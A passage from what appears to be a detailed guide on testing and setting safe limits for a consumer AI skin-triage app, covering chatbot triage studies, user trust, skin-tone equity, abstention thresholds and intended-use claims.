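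The three models date from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Better questions from a newer model might elicit more of what users leave out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The results favour having the example app ask every user a fixed set of questions about bleeding, itching and change, because users can forget to mention a symptom but will usually answer a direct question about it.

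### Tests of a chatbot without users

Other research has tested newer models' care-seeking advice, but without lay users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, 45 cases drawn from people's online descriptions of their symptoms. Each model chose among emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care ten times per case. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models did no better overall. Most errors were overtriage, and nearly every model identified the two emergency cases every time.

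Two emergencies are too few to show that a model is safe. Having so few also makes one of the study's suggestions look better than it is. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers raised accuracy by four points on average. This works when most cases are mild and most errors are overtriage. In a skin app, a melanoma would get a reassuring result if even one of the ten answers missed it.

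Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found a more alarming result with OpenAI's consumer health product, days after its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the patient quoted a friend's opinion, which gave 960 responses. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department visit.

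That figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses to four vignettes, which cover only two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the product made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the rate to 17%, and another choice of emergencies could have given a quite different figure.

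The format also forced ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels. In an ordinary conversation it might have added that the patient should go to hospital if their breathing got worse, but the test could not credit that. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no safer, because people give less complete information than the vignettes did. Bean and colleagues' findings make this plausible, though some real patients would also ignore bad advice and go to hospital. The Ramaswamy study is good evidence that the product can miss an emergency when the danger lies in how the patient is changing, as it does with a rash that spreads over a few hours, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

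Two smaller results matter for testing a skin app. In borderline cases, 13% of recommendations shifted when the opinion of a friend or relative was added, compared with 3% without it, and about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. A test should therefore let participants add their own theories, as real users do. The undertriage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the data are consistent with any gap from 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the study can't show that the product treats the two groups equally.

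### Whether people follow the advice

Urgency advice helps only if people act on it. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker. Its maker, Infermedica, employs members of the research team. Visitors chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, both of which used the same medical engine to produce advice. Some then answered a survey about what they planned to do.

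| Advice given | Chatbot users who planned to follow it | Questionnaire users who planned to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

People accepted advice to stay at home far more readily than advice to go to hospital. If skin app users behave the same way, many will ignore correct advice to go immediately, and undertriage will do more harm than an accuracy score suggests because most people will follow wrong advice to stay at home.

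The difference between the two columns is weaker evidence, because people chose their own interface and only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey. The difference between self-care and emergency advice appears in both columns and is too large to dismiss easily, although it too is based on what people said they planned to do.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, adds data on what users actually did. In a study by Judson and colleagues, 53% of the people whom a tool had triaged as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some of them may have been right not to go. In a study by Verzantvoort and colleagues, 60% of users who had received overly urgent advice (overtriage) intended to follow it. Across the studies in the review, undertriage ranged from 2% to 17% and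 overtriage from 8% to 29%. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

### SkinVision in an insured population

Dutch health insurers have paid for the SkinVision app since 2019. By 2021 it was available to 2.2 million insured people, of whom about 1% used it, according to The Hospitalist. Dutch researchers compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 non-users. Users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous condition, and also with a benign growth. Dermatology Times' *Digital App Successfully Detects Skin Cancers* reports a caution about overdiagnosis. The comparison can't separate the effect of the app from the worry that leads someone to download it.

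The same team then ran a randomised trial called SPOT. Marlies Wakkee, a dermatology researcher at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and her colleagues invited about 226,000 adults insured with one company, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. One group received free access to the app for a year. The researchers advised the control group to see a family doctor about any spot that worried them. The Hospitalist reports the 12-month results.

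| Outcome | Offered the app | Control group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancerous condition | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Healthcare visit for a benign spot | 3.9% | 2.6% | Below 0.001 |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more sought care for a harmless spot. The app did not lead to significantly more cancer diagnoses. A modest benefit is still possible, since the overall rate of skin cancer was somewhat higher in the app group, and only about 50 people in the trial had a melanoma.

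The control group was also unusually alert. Trial participants were diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous condition more often than people who had ignored the invitation (6.7% against 2.4%). Wakkee suspects that joining a study about suspicious spots prompted people in the control group to have theirs checked. The trial therefore shows what the app adds for people who already watch their skin and can easily see a doctor, but it shows much less about people who would otherwise do nothing.

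SkinVision supported the trial, but the disappointing result makes bias in the app's favor seem unlikely. In a second phase, both groups have access to the app for a year, and the researchers follow them for two more years. Because SkinVision advises against using the app on skin types IV to VI, neither phase is likely to provide much evidence about darker skin.

### When reassurance outweighs detection

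An app can send people to a doctor they would not otherwise have seen, but it can also lead them to cancel a visit they needed. In a pilot study, Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their family doctor about a spot whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk. Half said they would stay at home. The question was hypothetical, and the team is now studying what people actually do.

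A rough calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose 1,000 people with skin cancer use the example app, and 800 of them would have seen a doctor without it. Assume that half of those 800 would stay at home after a low-risk result, as in the pilot, and that half of the other 200 would see a doctor after a high-risk result.

| Sensitivity | See a doctor because of a correct flag | Stay at home because of a missed cancer | Net change in people seeing a doctor |
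|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 20 | +75 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 160 | −100 |

At 60% sensitivity, the app finds most of the cancers, but fewer people with cancer see a doctor than if the app did not exist. When users respond equally strongly to both results, the app makes no difference to how many people with cancer see a doctor if its sensitivity equals the share who would have gone anyway. An app with 95% sensitivity on light skin and 60% on dark skin could therefore help one group and harm the other while showing both the same words.

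The break-even point also depends on access to care. If only half of a group would have seen a doctor without the app, an app with 60% sensitivity does slightly more good than harm, as long as the people it flags can get an appointment. The response rates here are assumptions, and a maker has to measure them in its own users because accuracy tests don't measure them.

### Trust and disclaimers

People sometimes trust AI advice for poor reasons. One participant in Bean and colleagues' UK experiment explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Ramaswamy and colleagues cite *People overtrust AI-generated medical advice despite low accuracy*, a 2025 paper by Shekar and colleagues, as evidence that patients act on such advice whatever its quality. But chatbot users in the UK experiment also left out correct suggestions that the models had given them. A user test has to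 count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they leave out correct advice, because a design that simply increases trust would make the first mistake more common and the second less common.

Asking people about their own experience gives a more favourable picture. Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults and surveyed 546 for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. The interviewees used AI to judge how serious a symptom was and to manage it for the time being. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations highly also reported judging their illness more sensibly. However, the survey admitted only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it excluded anyone whom AI had persuaded to stay away for all of that time.

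Makers usually respond to the risk of overtrust with a disclaimer or advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to four chatbots and found advice to consult a professional in 97% of the 908 answers, although a third of the questions were of low urgency. The chatbots did use stronger wording for urgent questions, but a user who sees only her own answer can't tell whether "you should see a doctor" is specific to her case or routine advice.

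Reis and colleagues measured what the chatbots wrote but did not test how readers responded. They cite earlier research in which warnings changed whether people followed advice, and people were more critical of medical advice with an AI label. Neither result shows whether "this is not a diagnosis" would lead a reassured user to book an appointment. A disclaimer that reduced trust in all of the app's output could also make users less likely to act on a correct warning about a melanoma. Since a disclaimer has little effect on an app's legal status when the design contradicts it, the maker should judge it mainly by its effect on users.

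The maker should also check that warnings appear when needed. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

### A user-test protocol

The example app's maker can test users' decisions first with written cases, where a wrong decision harms nobody, and then with people who have real skin problems.

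Participants should have recently looked up a skin problem and have no clinical training. They should include older people, people who read with difficulty, and speakers of every language the app will support. A third should come from each of the three bands of Monk skin tones, so that the darkest band is large enough to analyse. The maker needs a wide range of cases (Google had 127), including many different serious ones. Clinicians should decide the right action and deadline for each case beforehand. Participants should mostly see cases on skin like their own, since they will compare it with the app's pictures.

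**Arms.** The maker assigns participants at random to one of four versions and also scores the model alone on the same cases.

| Arm | What participants use | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | Anything they would use at home, including general chatbots | Whether the app improves on what people already do |
| The app | The output and wording planned for release | How people decide with the real product |
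| Perfect output | The same screens, with answers from clinicians | How many errors would remain if the model were always right |
| No disclaimer | The app with its disclaimer removed | Whether the disclaimer changes what people do |

A company that plans to have dermatologists check some results could add a study arm that includes those checks. Swain, Masic and colleagues designed a randomised trial to make this comparison in *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, with trust and the intention to follow the advice as outcomes.

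The main outcome is what each participant says they would do next and how soon, on a scale from home care to the emergency department. Confidence, satisfaction and whether participants name the condition correctly are also worth recording, but they can improve while decisions don't, as in Google's experiment.

The maker should report undertriage as a share of urgent cases and overtriage as a share of minor ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 evaluations concern urgent cases. With one version of the app, participants undertriage 30 of the urgent cases and overtriage 100 of the minor ones. With another, they undertriage 80 and overtriage 50. Accuracy is 87% with both versions, but participants undertriage 10% of urgent cases with the first and 27% with the second.

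**Sample size.** Suppose 27% of choices are less urgent than they should be when people use their usual tools, as in Google's control group. The maker wants to show that the app makes this no more than five points worse. For an 80% chance of success if the app is truly no worse, each arm needs

7.85 × 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.05² ≈ 1,240 evaluations.

The 7.85 reflects that 80% chance and a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing an app that is five points worse. One person's answers to five cases tend to be similar, and a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the requirement by 40%, to about 1,740 evaluations, or 350 people. To draw a conclusion for each skin-tone band, the maker needs that many people in every band of every arm, or 4,200 in all. Tightening the margin to three points, the size of the gap Google found, would nearly triple the number.

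In the second stage, a few hundred people with skin problems photograph their own skin and answer the app's questions without help. Written cases don't test these steps because they come with usable photos and complete histories. Each person records what they plan to do before a clinician examines them the same day. The exam protects participants, as it did in the community study, and recording the plan first captures the decision they would have made alone. After release, the maker can ask users a month after they use the app whether they saw a doctor and, with their consent, check medical records for cancers that the app had rated low risk.

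The maker should set the highest acceptable undertriage rate before either stage begins and apply it to each band separately. If the darkest band fails with the app but passes with perfect output, the model's errors are the likely cause. If that band fails with both, the maker should also look at the wording and the example pictures, because better photos in the training data will not be enough.

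## Setting limits for underrepresented users

Suppose the example app passes its tests for light and medium skin, but the maker has found only nine people with dark skin and a confirmed skin cancer. Nine cases are too few to tell whether the app is safe for people with dark skin. The maker could exclude that group, cover fewer conditions, give the group weaker output, withhold an answer in individual cases, admit everyone with a warning, or delay the release to collect more data. Most real products, including DermaSensor in the US and DERM in the UK, combine several of these options.

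### The argument over exclusion

Vandersluis and Savulescu defend releasing a tool only to the groups it works for. Their first example is a tool that predicts outcomes for breast cancer patients, which Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women. The researchers left men out because men have about one case for every hundred in women and the disease differs between the sexes. This left men no worse off than before, whereas predictions from sparse data could have harmed them. Waiting for more data would have denied women a useful tool. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that melanoma is similar, with about one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned ones. If an app harms dark-skinned users overall, releasing it to everyone treats them as collateral damage.

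They accept that the melanoma case is harder, because past injustice may partly explain why the data are missing and a company of Google's size can afford to collect more. They distinguish it from the case of a hospital that turns dark-skinned patients away from its emergency room, because the hospital can end that policy at once, while nobody can produce an accurate algorithm on demand. They concede that the distinction is not sharp, since data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach people. They therefore want any exclusion to be public and temporary, with easier access to human diagnosis for the excluded group.

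A consumer app has most trouble meeting that last condition. NICE, the body that advises the NHS in England on treatments and tests, heard a case for access from Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the company said that a third of high-risk skin cancers are mistakenly sent to routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to 12 months. It added that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are on those lists more often because clinicians assess their skin less accurately. The company has a product to sell, but its argument is serious. If the alternative to an imperfect app is a long wait or no doctor at all, exclusion protects people from one risk and leaves them with another. In *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, a reply to Vandersluis and Savulescu, Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) raises the problem of declining human expertise. If clinicians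 come to rely on AI for most patients, people excluded from its use may have to depend on doctors who are out of practice.

Much of the disagreement is about what people would do without the app, since a less accurate app can still do some good where access to doctors is poor. But the maker has to know roughly how accurate the app is for that group, and nine cancers are too few to estimate this.

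The decision also depends on how much everyone else loses while the maker delays release. Vandersluis and Savulescu say their case depends on large benefits to light-skinned users, which nobody had proved for Google's app. The Dutch trial of SkinVision did not find significantly more cancers among people offered the app. Until a trial shows a larger benefit, the harm from delay looks smaller than the argument for selective release requires.

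### Excluding people with dark skin

The easiest limit to set is to exclude underrepresented users, as SkinVision does for people with Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI. This works if people obey it, but a phone app has no one to enforce the exclusion, so it has to ask users for their skin tone.

Suppose the example app shows the ten Monk swatches and refuses anyone who picks shades 8 to 10. Assume that users err about as much as the trained annotators who rated faces on this scale, and equally often in each direction. The app will then wrongly refuse about 31% of people whose true shade is 7 and wrongly admit about 31% of those whose true shade is 8. For true shades 6 and 9, the error falls to about 6%. The real figures may be worse, because users have no training and a strong reason to pick whichever swatch lets them continue.

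The cut-off is also arbitrary, because an app doesn't suddenly become unsafe between shades 7 and 8. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) argues for measuring a model's performance along a continuous scale of skin colour, because categories can hide differences within them. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* found that people with uncommon tones can get less accurate results even inside a well-represented group. A maker that must have a cut-off should set it at least one shade lighter than the first shade that failed, although this turns away more people who could have used the app safely.

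Some excluded people will use the app anyway, by picking a lighter swatch or borrowing a relative's phone. When the FDA eased its rules for skin cancer devices that dermatologists use, commenters raised the same worry, that the public would get hold of the devices. In Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the FDA answered that the devices are prescription-only, for physicians trained in skin cancer, and that untrained users would present different risks. A consumer app is available without a prescription, so its maker should test it on the excluded group as well.

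Discrimination law adds another difficulty. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers businesses that provide services to the public, and its definition of race includes colour. A business that treats people worse because of their colour generally can't defend this as proportionate. It can defend a neutral rule that happens to affect one group more, if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Refusing shades 8 to 10 looks like worse treatment because of colour, while refusing any photo that the model can't read looks like a neutral rule. The maker could argue that withholding an unsafe answer isn't worse treatment, but it would need legal advice before relying on that.

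In the US, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race or colour in health programmes that receive federal money. It is more likely to apply to a hospital that offers the app than to a company that sells it directly, though state laws may cover the company. NHS organisations have their own duty regarding discrimination, and NICE reminds them to consider unlawful discrimination when they apply its guidance. Vandersluis and Savulescu worry that the law in many countries may push makers to release a tool to everyone, even where excluding some people would protect them.

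Usage data and reports can show that an exclusion is failing. Many users may pick shade 7 and few shade 8, or people may restart the app and choose a lighter swatch. Complaints and cancer reports may also come from people the app should have refused.

### Covering less or claiming less

The maker can narrow the app for everyone. If the maker has good data on common rashes across all skin tones but few examples of cancers on dark skin, the app can cover rashes and give no opinion on moles. Nobody has to state their skin tone, and no group gets a worse product than another. Light-skinned users lose a mole checker that might have worked for them, which is the "levelling down" that Vandersluis and Savulescu object to. The app also has to recognise moles and decline to assess them, and if it mistakes a melanoma for eczema, the narrow scope has made things worse. The maker can check for this failure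 by measuring the share of test moles that the app treats as rashes in each skin-tone band.

Narrowing the intended use by body site is easier, because users know where the spot is. A rule that sends everyone with a spot on a palm or sole, or under a nail, to a doctor treats all users alike and protects people with dark skin, whose melanomas often appear in those places. But it also means the app does least for the cancers that dark-skinned users are most likely to have.

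Giving one group a weaker output is not always safer, as Google's experiment with a condition list showed. If an app's accuracy is untested for a group, it should not give that group reassuring results. The example app could give people with dark skin only the two results modelled on Apple's alerts, "see a doctor about this" and "this app can't rule out cancer".

Flagging without reassurance protects people from the worst error, a false all-clear, and still lets the app send some of them to a doctor early. But skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin, so nearly all the flags will be false alarms. Some users may also take the absence of a flag as good news, and only a user test can show whether they do. If only some users get this version, the app still has to sort people by skin tone, with the same errors near the cut-off. Giving everyone this version avoids the sorting.

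### Withholding an answer case by case

Abstention means that the tool declines to answer a particular case. It appeals to makers because it seems to need no groups at all. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) sets out the usual method. The software gives each photo *x* a score *s(x)* and compares it with a threshold *τ*:

- If *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, the app answers.
- If *s(x)* < *τ*, it declines.

The score can measure confidence, such as the probability the model gives to its first choice, or familiarity, meaning how closely the photo resembles the training photos. Two numbers then describe the result:

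coverage = P(*s(X)* ≥ *τ*)

error among answered cases = P(answer is wrong | *s(X)* ≥ *τ*)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers the error too.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the classic way to set the threshold, Chow's rule, under which a system declines to answer when the expected loss from answering is too high. Suppose the example app's maker judges a missed cancer to be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, which counts as a loss of 1. If the chance of cancer is *p*, reassuring the user has an expected loss of 200*p*, and sending them to a doctor has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Reassurance is better only when *p* is below 1/201, or about 0.5%. The rule works only if about 0.5% of the users given a 0.5% chance of cancer actually have it, which the maker can't check in a group with nine cancers.

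Now suppose the maker sets one threshold for everyone and tests the app on 400 people with skin cancer in each of two groups.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| People with skin cancer | 400 | 400 |
| Got an answer (coverage) | 360 (90%) | 260 (65%) |
| Correctly flagged | 342 | 247 |
| Wrongly reassured | 18 | 13 |
| Sensitivity among answered cases | 95% | 95% |
| Got no answer | 40 | 140 |
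| Flagged, as a share of all cancers | 86% | 62% |

A maker who reports only accuracy on answered cases can claim equal performance, even though 38% of the people with darker skin got no useful warning, compared with 14% of the others. Reporting a single coverage figure also hides this gap, because overall coverage is 87.5% if one case in ten comes from someone with darker skin.

Whether the difference harms anyone depends on what people do when the app declines to answer. Suppose everyone the app flags sees a doctor and nobody it reassures does. If everyone who gets no answer also goes, 18 people with lighter skin and 13 with darker skin miss out on seeing a doctor, so abstention serves people with darker skin slightly better. If only half of those without an answer go, 38 and 83 miss out. The wording of the refusal and whether the user can get an appointment therefore matter as much as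 the threshold.

Unequal coverage is likely when one group is scarce in the training data. A familiarity score will mark many photos of dark skin as unfamiliar, so abstention will exclude users without disclosing it. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measured how unevenly a single threshold can treat different groups in models that match images with text. It also cites a 2021 finding that abstention can widen the gaps between groups. A separate threshold for each group could equalise coverage, but only by answering more of the cases the model is uncertain about, and the app would again have to know each user's group.

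Confidence scores have the opposite weakness, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, DeepDerm's low cancer scores on dark skin would look like high confidence that the spots were harmless, so a rule based on confidence could have failed to flag many of the cancers DeepDerm missed.

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of eye photographs, shows how a threshold can fail on new data. The study set a threshold meant to give 95% accuracy on answered cases, then kept it fixed.

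| Test images | Coverage | Accuracy among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 88% | 94.7% |
| First outside collection (JSIEC) | 67% | 85.0% |
| Second outside collection (RFMiD) | 59% | 66.5% |

The model declined more of the outside images, which were harder, but it still answered far too many of them incorrectly. The example app could do the same on dark skin, with both lower coverage and lower accuracy.

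*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) examined a related method on skin images. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the set contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only on average. In a hypothetical population that is 95% white and 5% Black, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients and still meet the 90% target. The study found a similar gap between diagnoses in the HAM10000 images. The sets left out melanoma more often than they should have, but the overall guarantee held because they did better than required on ordinary moles.

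Vandersluis and Savulescu also cite technical work suggesting that scores may be unreliable for unfamiliar cases. They think a maker with no reliable way to exclude people should delay the release. Abstention is still useful, particularly for blurred photos and rare conditions. A maker who uses it should report, for each group, the coverage and what people did after a refusal.

### Admitting everyone with a warning

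With a warning, people who have no better option can still use the tool and are accurately informed about the evidence. But the decision to trust a result then falls to the user, who is least able to make it. A man with type VI skin who reads "less accurate on darker skin" still doesn't know whether to believe the "low risk" on his screen. Vandersluis and Savulescu would accept general release if the app still does that group more good than harm and comes with accurate sensitivity and specificity figures for each group. The maker in this example doesn't have those figures.

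DermaSensor is an example of a device with warnings meant for professionals. The handheld scanner shines light on a spot and returns "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", with a score in the second case. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help physicians who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over. The doctor must already think the spot is suspicious. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, gives the evidence behind those limits.

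In the main study of 1,005 people with 1,579 suspicious spots, the device detected 95.5% of the skin cancers. Of the 48 spots that were melanomas or severely atypical moles, 12 were on skin types IV to VI. The device caught 10 of the 12, and the primary care doctors caught 8. The FDA said this suggested a margin of safety, but with only 12 cases, the device's true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. In a separate test, doctors did worse on type IV skin when they saw the device's result than when they didn't (58% against 73%), but that result came from two lesions.

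The FDA left people under 40 out of the indication but kept people with skin types IV to VI in, with a limitation in the labelling. The study had enrolled adults aged 22 and over, and the device caught 5 of 7 melanomas and severely atypical moles in people under 40, compared with 37 of 41 in older patients. The current text, in DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025), keeps both the age limit and the skin-type limitation. It notes that there is less data on melanoma in types IV to VI, and advises doctors to base referral of suspicious pigmented spots in those patients primarily on clinical concern.

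A doctor can follow that instruction by trusting their own judgement over the device's result. A lay user has no clinical concern to fall back on, so the example app can't use the same instruction. DermaSensor's limits are also easier to follow in a clinical setting. All 30 clinicians in its usability test could identify the indications for use, and a doctor can check a patient's age and skin.

Marketing can also weaken a label's warning. A DermaSensor (2026) brochure advertises 96% sensitivity for all skin cancers "across Fitzpatrick skin types". According to OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection*, sensitivity was 96% for types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI, the latter based on 48 cancers. The brochure doesn't contradict the label, because its claim covers all skin cancers together and the label's caution covers melanoma, but a busy doctor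 may remember only the brochure.

The FDA also required the maker to keep testing the device after launch in patients who represent the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. The FDA's 2026 order on dermatologists' devices similarly requires makers to test across skin types and name in the labelling any group for whom they have not validated the device. Unless the FDA decides otherwise, makers must also collect data after launch, which may fill gaps for groups in whom the disease is rare. The FDA's advisers had favoured this flexibility, but they also wanted higher accuracy from devices that work alone, as the example app does, than from those that assist a doctor.

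A user test would reveal a failing warning in a consumer app. If people with dark skin act on a "low risk" result as often with the warning as without it, the warning protects the maker more than the user.

### Adding a human reader

DERM's instructions for patients advise caution on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, while NICE attached a stronger safeguard to its use in the NHS. DERM has the EU's Class III mark, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. In 2025, NICE conditionally recommended it for three years while the company gathers more evidence. In the NHS, DERM uses photos taken by trained staff to sort people whom a family doctor has already referred urgently for suspected skin cancer.

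NICE's committee found little evidence on darker skin. One of the two main studies included no Black patients, and in the other they made up 1%. The company's own data from patients with skin types V and VI showed no missed cancers, but the committee considered the numbers too small to be conclusive. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) requires a healthcare professional to give a second read to every spot on black or brown skin for all three years. NICE treats accuracy in that group as one of two essential kinds of evidence. It checks progress every year and can withdraw the guidance if the company falls behind. NICE updated the guidance in March 2026 without changing the recommendations.

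Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* puts this more softly, stating that there is no evidence that DERM underperforms on black or brown skin and that local services can decide how to apply NICE's advice on reducing risk. The first point is true but weak, because studies with almost no Black patients could hardly have found underperformance.

This is the best available model for keeping an underrepresented group within the intended use. Patients with dark skin get the same service, and each reviewed case helps fill the gap in evidence. The review takes professional time. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. DERM does not assess about a quarter of spots on the urgent pathway, including those on the palms and soles, which usually go straight to a dermatologist.

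The example app could have dermatologists read every photo from users with darker skin. At two minutes each, 10,000 such photos a year would take about 330 hours. Google seems to have done something similar with Derm Assist, sending doubtful images to a human before showing a result, according to Vandersluis and Savulescu. They call the idea potentially elegant, but compare it to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, and question whether it is transparent and whether it could scale. The dermatologists who judged the Stanford photos also missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, so the reviewer must be able to refer users for an in-person examination.

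Skin Analytics has since announced a smartphone version, DERM Zero, also in Class III. *Smartphone App Provides Clinical-grade Skin Cancer Check*, from Medical Design and Development, describes it as available through healthcare providers, including pharmacies, without a dermoscope or a second review by a clinician. The announcement doesn't mention skin tone. NICE assessed DERM only for use after referral, so its findings don't show that DERM is safe in a pharmacy without that review.

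### Waiting for data, or making it

Holding the release avoids both giving users untested answers and offering an unequal product, but it keeps the app from everyone it would have helped. The delay can also last indefinitely, since the maker needs dozens of confirmed cancers in the missing group. The warning signs are an empty recruitment log and a release date that keeps moving. Meanwhile, people will ask a general chatbot about the same mole. A partial release can also stall, because the maker has less reason to finish the work once the app is earning money from light-skinned users. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that the plan for excluded groups is sound and on time, and NICE's annual reviews and threat of withdrawal come close to that.

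Synthetic images seem to offer a quick way to add images of dark skin to training data. In *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026) adapted an image generator using 1,407 images of dark skin from the ISIC archive, then used it to produce 808 more. They reported 92.14% accuracy for a classifier trained on the enlarged dataset.

That number is weak evidence of how well the classifier finds cancer on dark skin. The test set mixed real and synthetic images. The classifier separated spots that arise from pigment cells from all others, which puts melanomas and harmless moles in the same category. About 82% of the original images showed spots that don't arise from pigment cells, so always guessing that category would have been right about four times in five. The team also identified dark skin by calculating the individual typology angle from the images.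 On dermoscope photos, this method barely agrees with a colorimeter, so some of the 1,407 images may show lighter skin.

A second test was better designed. Software that outlines spots improved on real images held back from training, which suggests that the synthetic images carried some useful information about shape. But if the 1,407 images the generator learned from include no melanoma on the sole of a foot, it can't reliably produce one. Shabu and colleagues themselves describe the clinical validity of such images as largely unverified. The maker can reasonably add synthetic images to the training data and see whether accuracy on real dark skin improves, but should never count them towards the cancers needed in a test.

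### Limits for the example app

The table is for an app that assesses both rashes and moles, and whose maker set the pass marks before testing. If more than one row applies, the maker should use the strictest limit.

| What the maker finds | Limit to set | What the user sees | Sign that the limit is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every band of skin tone passes, both for accuracy and for users' decisions | None by skin tone | The normal output | Later cancers cluster in one band |
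| Too few cancers on dark skin to judge, but rashes pass in every band | Rashes only, or mole flags for everyone with no "low risk" result | "This app can't rule out cancer. Show this spot to a doctor." | Moles get through as rashes, or users take the absence of a flag as good news |
| The app clearly misses cancers on dark skin | No mole assessment for anyone until it is fixed; if the maker still excludes by skin tone, a cut-off at least one shade lighter than the first failure, after legal advice | The reason for the limit, and where to get seen | Users restart and pick a lighter swatch |
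| No band has enough data on palms, soles and nails | Exclude those sites for everyone | Advice to see a doctor, whatever the spot looks like | Users enter a different body site |
| Accuracy on answered cases is equal, but coverage is 90% and 65% | Human review of declined cases, or no release | A person's answer within a stated time | Declined users don't see a doctor, or the review queue grows |
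| The model passes, but users with dark skin still choose care that is not urgent enough | Change the wording and example pictures, then test again | Clearer urgency advice | The gap remains in the second test |
| The excluded group has little access to doctors | Pay for human review, or hold the release in that area | A route to an appointment | Users never reach the appointment |
| The maker can't collect the missing data within a fixed period | Make the narrower scope permanent and say so | A plain statement of what the app doesn't cover | The limit still carries the label "temporary" years later |

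## Writing the claims and keeping them true after release

Limits protect users only if the maker writes them into the intended-use statement and repeats them wherever users look. Suppose the example app's urgency advice for rashes passed testing in all three bands of Monk skin tones, for both the model's accuracy and what users decided to do. Only nine people with dark skin had a confirmed skin cancer. No band had enough photos of palms, soles and nails, and everyone in the tests was aged 18 to 75. The maker decides to cover rashes and leave out moles.

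### The statement, clause by clause

A weak statement for this app might read:

> The app uses advanced AI to help people of all skin tones check and understand their skin. It is for information only and does not provide a diagnosis.

A statement that the tests support is longer and promises less:

> The app is for people aged 18 to 75 without clinical training who have a new or worsening rash. It analyses three photos taken with a listed phone and the user's answers to fixed questions. It advises the user to care for the rash at home, see a doctor within a stated number of days, or seek emergency care. It does not name a disease. It does not assess moles, other single spots, or problems on the palms, soles or nails, and it tells users with any of these to see a doctor.

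| Part | Weak version | Supported version | Evidence for the supported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | "People" | Adults without clinical training, for their own rash | A test in which lay users chose a next step from the app's real screens |
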